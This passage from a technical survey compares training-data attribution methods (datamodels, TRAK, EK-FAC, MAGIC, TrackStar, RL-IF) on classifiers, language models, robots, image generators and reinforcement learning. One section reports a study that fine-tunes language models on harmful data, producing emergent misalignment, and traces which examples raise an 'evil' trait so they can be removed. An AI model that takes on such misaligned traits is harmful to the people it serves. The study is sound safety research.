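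Small models can also help choose training data for larger ones. Khaddaj and colleagues used TRAK scores from models of 125 million to 760 million parameters to select text, then trained a 760-million-parameter model on each selection. Every selection led to much better results on two language tasks than random text did. The benefit began to shrink only when the small model's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's.

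Small models do not help with the single-model target, which is how one particular large model would have responded to the data with its own seed. They have different parameters and follow different training runs, so they can only indicate how large models tend to respond.

### From retraining to metagradients in robotics

Robotics researchers have faced the choice between datamodels and metagradients. In *DataMIL*, Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) wanted to select demonstrations from large collections to train a robot for a particular task. Each task is a query, and the natural model output is the trained robot's success rate.

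The first experiments used MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated tasks, and small networks that were quick to train. Fitting datamodels required training 10,000 networks, which took 60 to 70 GPU-hours. All 50 tasks shared those networks, so this came to only one or two hours per task. Metagradients took about an hour per task on a less powerful chip. The two methods therefore took about the same total computing time for all 50 tasks, but for a single task metagradients took roughly one-sixtieth as long.

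Training thousands of copies of Octo, a larger transformer model that controls robots from camera images, was impractical, so Dass and colleagues used only metagradients. Selecting data took 16 to 20 hours on four chips for LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and three to four days on four A100s for a collection of 300,000 real robot recordings.

The switch required two compromises. The first was to replace the success rate, which has no useful gradient, with the loss on a few held-out demonstrations. A datamodel can use the success rate directly, because a regression can predict any measurable number. The second was to differentiate through only the last 100 steps of training, out of 2,100 for LIBERO and 5,100 for the real recordings. This saves a lot of computation but misses the effect of examples on earlier steps, so the scores are not the exact slopes that MAGIC computes.

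On a simulated pick-and-place task, robots trained on data selected in any of three ways succeeded far more often than robots trained on all the data. The most successful selection method used regression and the success rate. Using the loss instead of the success rate reduced success slightly, and then using metagradients instead of regression reduced it slightly again.

With Octo, the average success rate on ten LIBERO tasks was 37.8%, barely above the 36.4% for the best similarity-based method. On real robots, the success rate was 61%, compared with 40% for the best alternative, but these tests used one training seed and 10 to 39 trials per task. Dass and colleagues measured how well models trained on the selected data performed, not whether the scores predicted the outputs of retrained models, so their results can't be converted into an LDS.

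### Which published scores can be compared

The table lists LDS results whose cost and test protocol are both known. Scores from the same test can be compared directly because every method was evaluated against the same retrained models.

| Test | Method | Computation for the scores | LDS | Fraction removed | Retrained models per subset | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Datamodel | 100,000 trainings | 0.320 | 50% | 1 | Average |
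| Park and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Datamodel | 5,000 trainings | 0.199 | 50% | 5 | Average |
| Same test | TRAK | 20 trainings and gradient passes | 0.271 | 50% | 5 | Average |
| Same test | TRAK | 100 trainings and gradient passes | 0.355 | 50% | 5 | Average |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | EK-FAC | Curvature fit and gradient pass | 0.25 | 50% | 10 to 100 | Average |
| Same test | ASTRA | Several models, with a solver run per query on each | 0.6 | 50% | 10 to 100 | Average |
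| Ilyas and Engstrom, CIFAR-10 | Better of TRAK and EK-FAC | Mostly shared by all queries | 0.25 | 1% | 1, same seed | Single model |
| Same test | MAGIC | 3 to 5 trainings per query | 0.96 | 1% | 1, same seed | Single model |
| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | SPELL | 50 backward and 50 forward passes for 500 queries | 0.335 | 1% | 1, same seed | Single model |
| Same test | MAGIC | 500 backward passes for 500 queries | 0.909 | 1% | 1, same seed | Single model |
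| Vary and colleagues, GPT-2 | EK-FAC | 10 models, each with a curvature fit and gradient pass | 0.464 | 50% | 5 | Average |

Comparisons between tests need more care. After correction for seed noise, the datamodel scores roughly 0.67 and TRAK roughly 0.46, although the datamodel's uncorrected score is lower (0.320 against 0.355). ASTRA's 0.6 needs almost no such correction because its test averaged over many more retrained models. If the networks are similar enough to compare, ASTRA would fall between the two while using a small fraction of the datamodel's compute.

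Comparing MAGIC's 0.96 with the 0.320 for datamodels is the least valid comparison here, because the target, the fraction of data removed and the seed noise all differ. None of these tests scored MAGIC and a datamodel fitted to 100,000 or more networks against the same retrained models.

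## Evidence from language models, image generators and reinforcement learning

The usual LDS test requires training 500 models. Tice and colleagues' language models are small by current standards, but training 500 of them would take about 10 million hours on an H100 chip. Chang and colleagues call such tests intractable for full-scale pretraining.

To reduce the amount of retraining, some researchers test a method on fine-tuning, as Ilyas and Engstrom did with MAGIC on Gemma-2B, or pretrain much smaller models. Others retrain only a few times, after removing data they chose for the purpose. Many studies of large models check only whether the top-ranked examples are relevant to the query. They don't test counterfactual prediction, which requires comparing the method's estimate with what a model does after its training data changes.

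### EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest networks analysed with influence functions were vision transformers with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to make approximating the inverse Hessian practical, but computing a gradient for every training passage still took a lot of computation. They reduced this by preselecting passages that shared words with the query, or by scoring dozens of queries in a single pass over the passages. Even so, they could search only part of the pretraining data, at least 10 million passages in most experiments.

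Their most consistent finding was that the influential passages differed with model size. In one query, an assistant turns down a deal that would let it trade some harmlessness for helpfulness, and warns of a race to the bottom. For a model with 810 million parameters, an influential passage about parody and misinformation shared little with this reply except the phrase "race to the bottom". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage discussed how to design the objectives of an AI agent. They also found that influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases in a passage were in the opposite order.

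These are patterns in the estimates, which Grosse and colleagues could not check against retrained models. They instead compared EK-FAC with the proximal Bregman response function, and EK-FAC matched it about as well as LiSSA, a much slower solver, did. But that function describes a small adjustment to a finished model. They did not address how well it reflects training, and they expected it to miss large reorganisations inside the network. The influence estimates also came from the pretrained model, although a fine-tuned assistant wrote the replies, and they covered only some of the pretrained model's layers.

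Some high-scoring passages got nearly all of their influence from a few tokens and looked irrelevant to the query. Grosse and colleagues left most of these out of the examples they displayed. They didn't know whether such passages reflected an error in the algorithm or a real influence, and couldn't find out without retraining.

### TrackStar: searching a whole pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues did not have to sample. In the C4 study described earlier, they scored every passage in the corpus. Their method, TrackStar, computes a short vector for each passage once and reuses it for every query:

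1. Compute the gradient of the passage's loss, summed over its tokens.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the optimiser already tracks during training. This stops a few unusual parameters from dominating.
3. Project the result to 65,536 numbers.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a curvature matrix estimated partly from training gradients and partly from query gradients.
5. Scale the vector to length 1.

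The score is the inner product of the passage's vector and the query's. Step 4 uses query gradients to correct for the templates that factual queries share, such as "is located in the following country". Without this correction, many top passages merely resemble the template.

Step 5 matters most. Suppose the query's vector is (1, 0), a short relevant passage has the vector (1, 0) and a long irrelevant one has (3, 10). Without scaling, their inner products with the query are 1 and 3, so the irrelevant passage ranks higher. After scaling, the scores are 1 and 0.29, so the relevant passage ranks higher.

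Chang and colleagues first tested retrieval on 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with labels showing which sentences state each fact. The table uses the same two measures as their C4 test: how high the sentences stating the fact rank (1 is best), and how much one extra training step on a retrieved sentence raises the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Finding sentences that state the fact | Rise after one extra step |
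|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| Text embeddings | 0.620 | 0.31% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| Plain inner product of gradients | 0.064 | 0.35% |
| Same, scaled to length 1 | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | not applicable | 0.52% |

Small tests can overstate how well a method works. Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK scored 0.401 when each query had only 300 distractors, as in earlier work, but 0.001 against all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute the low score mainly to this version's choice of output function and its lack of scaling.

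The C4 results reported earlier followed the same pattern. TrackStar searched 365 million passages and put one stating the fact in its top ten for 51.5% of the queries. The stored vectors take up 87 terabytes. The search also helped to explain errors, finding text that supported the model's answer for 28.5% of the answers marked wrong. Many of these answers were acceptable alternatives. For example, the model answered "actor" for Ricky Gervais, where the benchmark listed "comedian".

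The first column measures relevance. The second measures a causal effect, but of adding text rather than removing it. It also checks only that the top passages have large effects, not that the scores predict how large. TrackStar scales every vector to length 1, which discards information about size, so a sum of its scores doesn't estimate the combined effect of a group of passages. This may be one reason TrackStar had a lower LDS than EK-FAC in Quirke and colleagues' GPT-2 comparison.

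### Training with and without a property

A model doesn't necessarily learn a fact from a passage that states it. Sindlinger and colleagues tried to identify the text that models did learn from by training each model twice, once on a full corpus and once on the same corpus without the sentences that carry some property. If only the first model handles the property correctly, the removed sentences are probably responsible, and a good attribution method should find them.

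They chose four grammatical patterns, which they tested with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect:

- **Quantifiers after "there".** "There are few cars" is correct and "There are all cars" is not.
- **Reflexives.** "The boy hurt himself", not "herself".
- **Question word order.** "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"
- **Negative polarity items.** Words such as "anymore" need a setting such as negation, so "I'm not playing anymore" is correct and "I'm playing anymore" is not.

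The models were GPT-2-type networks with up to 356 million parameters, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. A model passed a pair of sentences if it gave the correct one a higher probability. For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about pairs of entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and added a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different phrasings. To filter out the facts, they removed every sentence that mentioned both entities, and sentences that mentioned just one if that entity was fairly rare.

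The table shows how filtering affected the models trained on the most data. The last two columns give the number of test items that only one of the two models got right.

| Property | Items | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Only full model right | Only filtered model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 1,000 | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
| Negative polarity items | 100 | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
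| Question word order | 1,000 | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
| Reflexives | 1,000 | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

Filtering worked much better for grammar than for facts. The full Wikipedia model answered 659 factual questions correctly, and the filtered version still got 398 of them right. It also got 158 right that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the loss of competing answers. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw can make "Prague" the top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. But each condition had only one training run, and the two models were trained on their data in different orders. If many of the 158 gains are random variation, a similar number of the 261 losses probably are too, and no attribution method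 could trace those losses to the removed sentences.

Sindlinger and colleagues then took the items that only the full model got right and searched a sample of about 5 million training sentences for the ones responsible. They compared gradient similarity (which has no curvature correction), TrackStar (without the optimiser's averages) and K-FAC, all with compressed gradients scaled to length 1. To isolate the property, they scored each training sentence against the correct and incorrect test sentences and ranked by the difference. The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that carry the property.

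| Property | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Question word order | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was best on all four patterns. On facts, TrackStar was best and K-FAC was a close second, but no method got above 35% on the openly licensed text or 26% on Wikipedia. The amount of training data made only a modest difference, except that the methods found reflexives more reliably in models trained on less data.

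BM25 found reflexives perfectly, because searching for the word "himself" is enough to find them. It matched the best gradient method on question word order and did worse on everything else. The comparison on facts put BM25 at a disadvantage, because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the answer, leaving it one word to search for. It did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone. That setting is more realistic, because someone investigating an output doesn't usually have a matched incorrect version. Without the incorrect sentence, K-FAC became much worse at finding reflexives and negative polarity items.

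Many of the misses were still related to the query. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments such as a place and a date, which probably ranked high because scaling gives a single mention more weight in a short text. Some of the labels are also wrong. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for question word order found only 62% of the real cases, so even a perfect method would have some correct results counted as misses.

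Recovering a labelled property is a different task from predicting a retrained output. The paired models show the effect of a whole group of sentences, but the test compares attribution scores with labels, not with the second model's outputs. A method could get a perfect score by listing ten "himself" sentences that made no difference because thousands of others teach the same thing, while a method that correctly found that the "knee" sentences matter could score zero. The same models could be used for a counterfactual test, since they give each test sentence's probability with and without the group. One could add up the removed sentences' scores for each query and check whether the totals predict which probabilities change most.

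### Replacing the query's loss with a concept

Ordinary influence functions ask about the loss on one particular reply, so they tend to favour training text that shares its wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, used a different output function to study broader traits such as malice. Let a(x; θ) be the model's internal activations at one layer when it processes the query x, and let v be a direction in that space that corresponds to the trait. The output is then

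φ(θ) = vᵀ a(x; θ),

and the rest of the influence formula stays the same, with EK-FAC for the curvature. In one example, a model gives violent advice about revenge and mentions identity checks and speech laws along the way. Influence functions on the loss pointed to clusters of training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The concept version pointed to slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

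Kowal and colleagues tested such estimates by retraining. They fine-tuned two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were harmful, containing extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty arithmetic. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers ranked the examples by estimated contribution to a trait, removed those at the top or the bottom, fine-tuned again and had another language model rate the trait from 0 to 100.

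Retraining confirms the gain over ordinary influence functions here. Kowal and colleagues report that removing data chosen by the concept version changed the trait more, for both traits and on all four datasets. Small subsets could have large effects. Fine-tuning on all of the insecure-code data gave an "evil" score of about 1, while fine-tuning on only the top-ranked part gave a score roughly ten times as high.

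The results are less clear on ordinary data. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter base model on OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Kowal and colleagues then fine-tuned on only the examples that each method ranked as safest. The concept version did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions with very small selections, though the difference was within the error bars, and did better once the selection exceeded 10% of the data. The best result came from a much simpler method, which measures how strongly each training example activates the direction v. With 5% of the data, it kept the instruction-following score at 67 and limited the "evil" score to 0.8. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the concept version.

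So the direction probably accounts for much of the improvement. It supplies information about the trait that the judge rates, whereas ordinary influence functions get that information only indirectly, from a few replies. In the synthetic datasets, half of the examples are harmful by design, so recognising harmful text already helps considerably in finding useful removals. These are real counterfactual experiments, but they test whether a ranking picks out useful removals, not whether the scores predict how much the trait will change, and they include no LDS.

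### Image generators and the choice of output function

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. To train the model, the developer adds noise ε to an image, and the network predicts that noise as ε̂. The loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖².

Applying TRAK to a diffusion model requires an output function, and the training loss is the natural candidate. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced D-TRAK, an adaptation of TRAK, and found that output functions with less theoretical justification achieved a higher LDS than the loss. According to *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), D-TRAK first used the diffusion loss as the output function and dropped TRAK's factor for how badly the model fits each training example. Replacing the loss with another function then improved the results further.

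The error term in the loss gradient plausibly explains why D-TRAK does better with a different function, though nobody has shown that it does. The gradient of the loss, −2(ε − ε̂)ᵀ∇ε̂, multiplies the gradient of the prediction by the error. The error varies with the random noise and is small wherever the network predicts well, which could hide most of what the gradient would reveal about the training data. A function such as ‖ε̂‖² is a strange measure of performance because it ignores the true noise, but its gradient doesn't contain the error. TRAK avoids the problem in classifiers by keeping the output's gradient and the error term separate. The D-TRAK paper offers no satisfactory theory to explain why its version does better or to determine whether a better choice exists.

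This makes retraining more important. If we can't choose the output function from theory, we have to compare the candidates by their LDS on generators small enough to retrain, and that ranking might not hold for a large generator.

Later work has nevertheless built on D-TRAK. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) adopts its single-model setting, which uses one generator trained on the full dataset instead of an ensemble trained on random subsets. This avoids training extra models but loses the averaging across models that helped TRAK on classifiers.

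Some newer comparisons use relevance as the main measure. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, tried to identify the training images that account for one aspect of a generated picture, such as its shape or colour. Their method runs the generator on the same noisy image with two prompts that differ only in that aspect, and records how the internal activations differ at each step. It then searches for training images with a similar pattern of differences. They call these differences counterfactual, although they come from changing the prompt, not the training data.

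In one test, a generator trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles was made to produce red triangles. The correct training images to credit for the shape were the blue triangles. Triangles made up 92% of the proposed method's top ten images for shape, compared with 37% for *Diffusion Attribution Score*, 34% for TRAK and 1% for D-TRAK. Random choice would give about 33% if the three groups were the same size.

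D-TRAK's low score of 1% may not be a failure. No training image is both red and a triangle, so a method that produces a single ranking of training images for the whole generated picture can't do well on both shape and colour. Ranking red circles first is reasonable for a red triangle, but it scores zero on shape. Retraining could test whether those circles really matter more to the output.

### When the model produces its own training data

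In reinforcement learning, a policy (the model that chooses actions) acts in an environment, and the training algorithm updates it according to the rewards it receives. The updated policy then collects the next round of data. Removing one record therefore changes both the later parameters and the data the policy goes on to collect, so there is no fixed training set to take a subset of.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extended differentiation through training to this case. Let Δ₀ be the change in the parameters at the start of a round that results from removing a record earlier on. Each update in the round turns the current change Δ into

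(I − ηH)Δ + BΔ₀.

The first term is the same as in ordinary unrolling, with step size η and Hessian H. The second describes the effect of collecting different data. B combines the gradient of the loss on each new record with the gradient of the log-probability that the policy would produce that record. Suppose a model has one parameter and one update per round, with I − ηH = 0.9 and B = 0.2. The first term shrinks a change of 0.1 to 0.09, but the second adds 0.02, so the change grows to 0.11.

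Short-term estimates can be misleading. In a spacecraft-landing task, Liu and colleagues found records that seemed harmful over one round of training but helped in the long run.

They measured an LDS for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, over just two rounds of training. For each of 100 random subsets, they removed 4,096 samples and retrained 32 times, with the changed policy collecting fresh data each time. They recorded the average change in validation loss, so the experiment tests the average target. They repeated it with three seeds.

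| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the data-collection term | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.192 | 0.218 |

This is a proper counterfactual test, and following the later updates clearly helps. But the scores are low, even though each true value is an average over 32 runs. The data-collection term made almost no difference, which fits Liu and colleagues' theory that it is often a small correction.

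The data-collection term may matter more in other environments. On FrozenLake, a simple navigation game, the Pearson correlation between the estimates and leave-one-out effects from 256 retraining runs was 0.69 for full RL-IF, 0.46 without the data-collection term and 0.54 for TracIn. FrozenLake has a larger step size and a much flatter loss, so later updates erase less of a change. However, the standard errors on the two lower correlations are about 0.16, so the advantage of the full method is uncertain.

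Liu and colleagues also used the version that needs less computation to filter data. They trained for up to five rounds, removed the records with the most harmful estimated effects, went back to the start of those rounds and trained again on the remaining records. Across six control tasks, this matched the performance of standard training with 43% less collected data on average. They also trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to produce less toxic text, and filtering reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training did. These experiments show that ranking records by estimated effect is useful for choosing what to discard, but the evidence that RL-IF predicts the effect of a removal comes only from the small control tasks.
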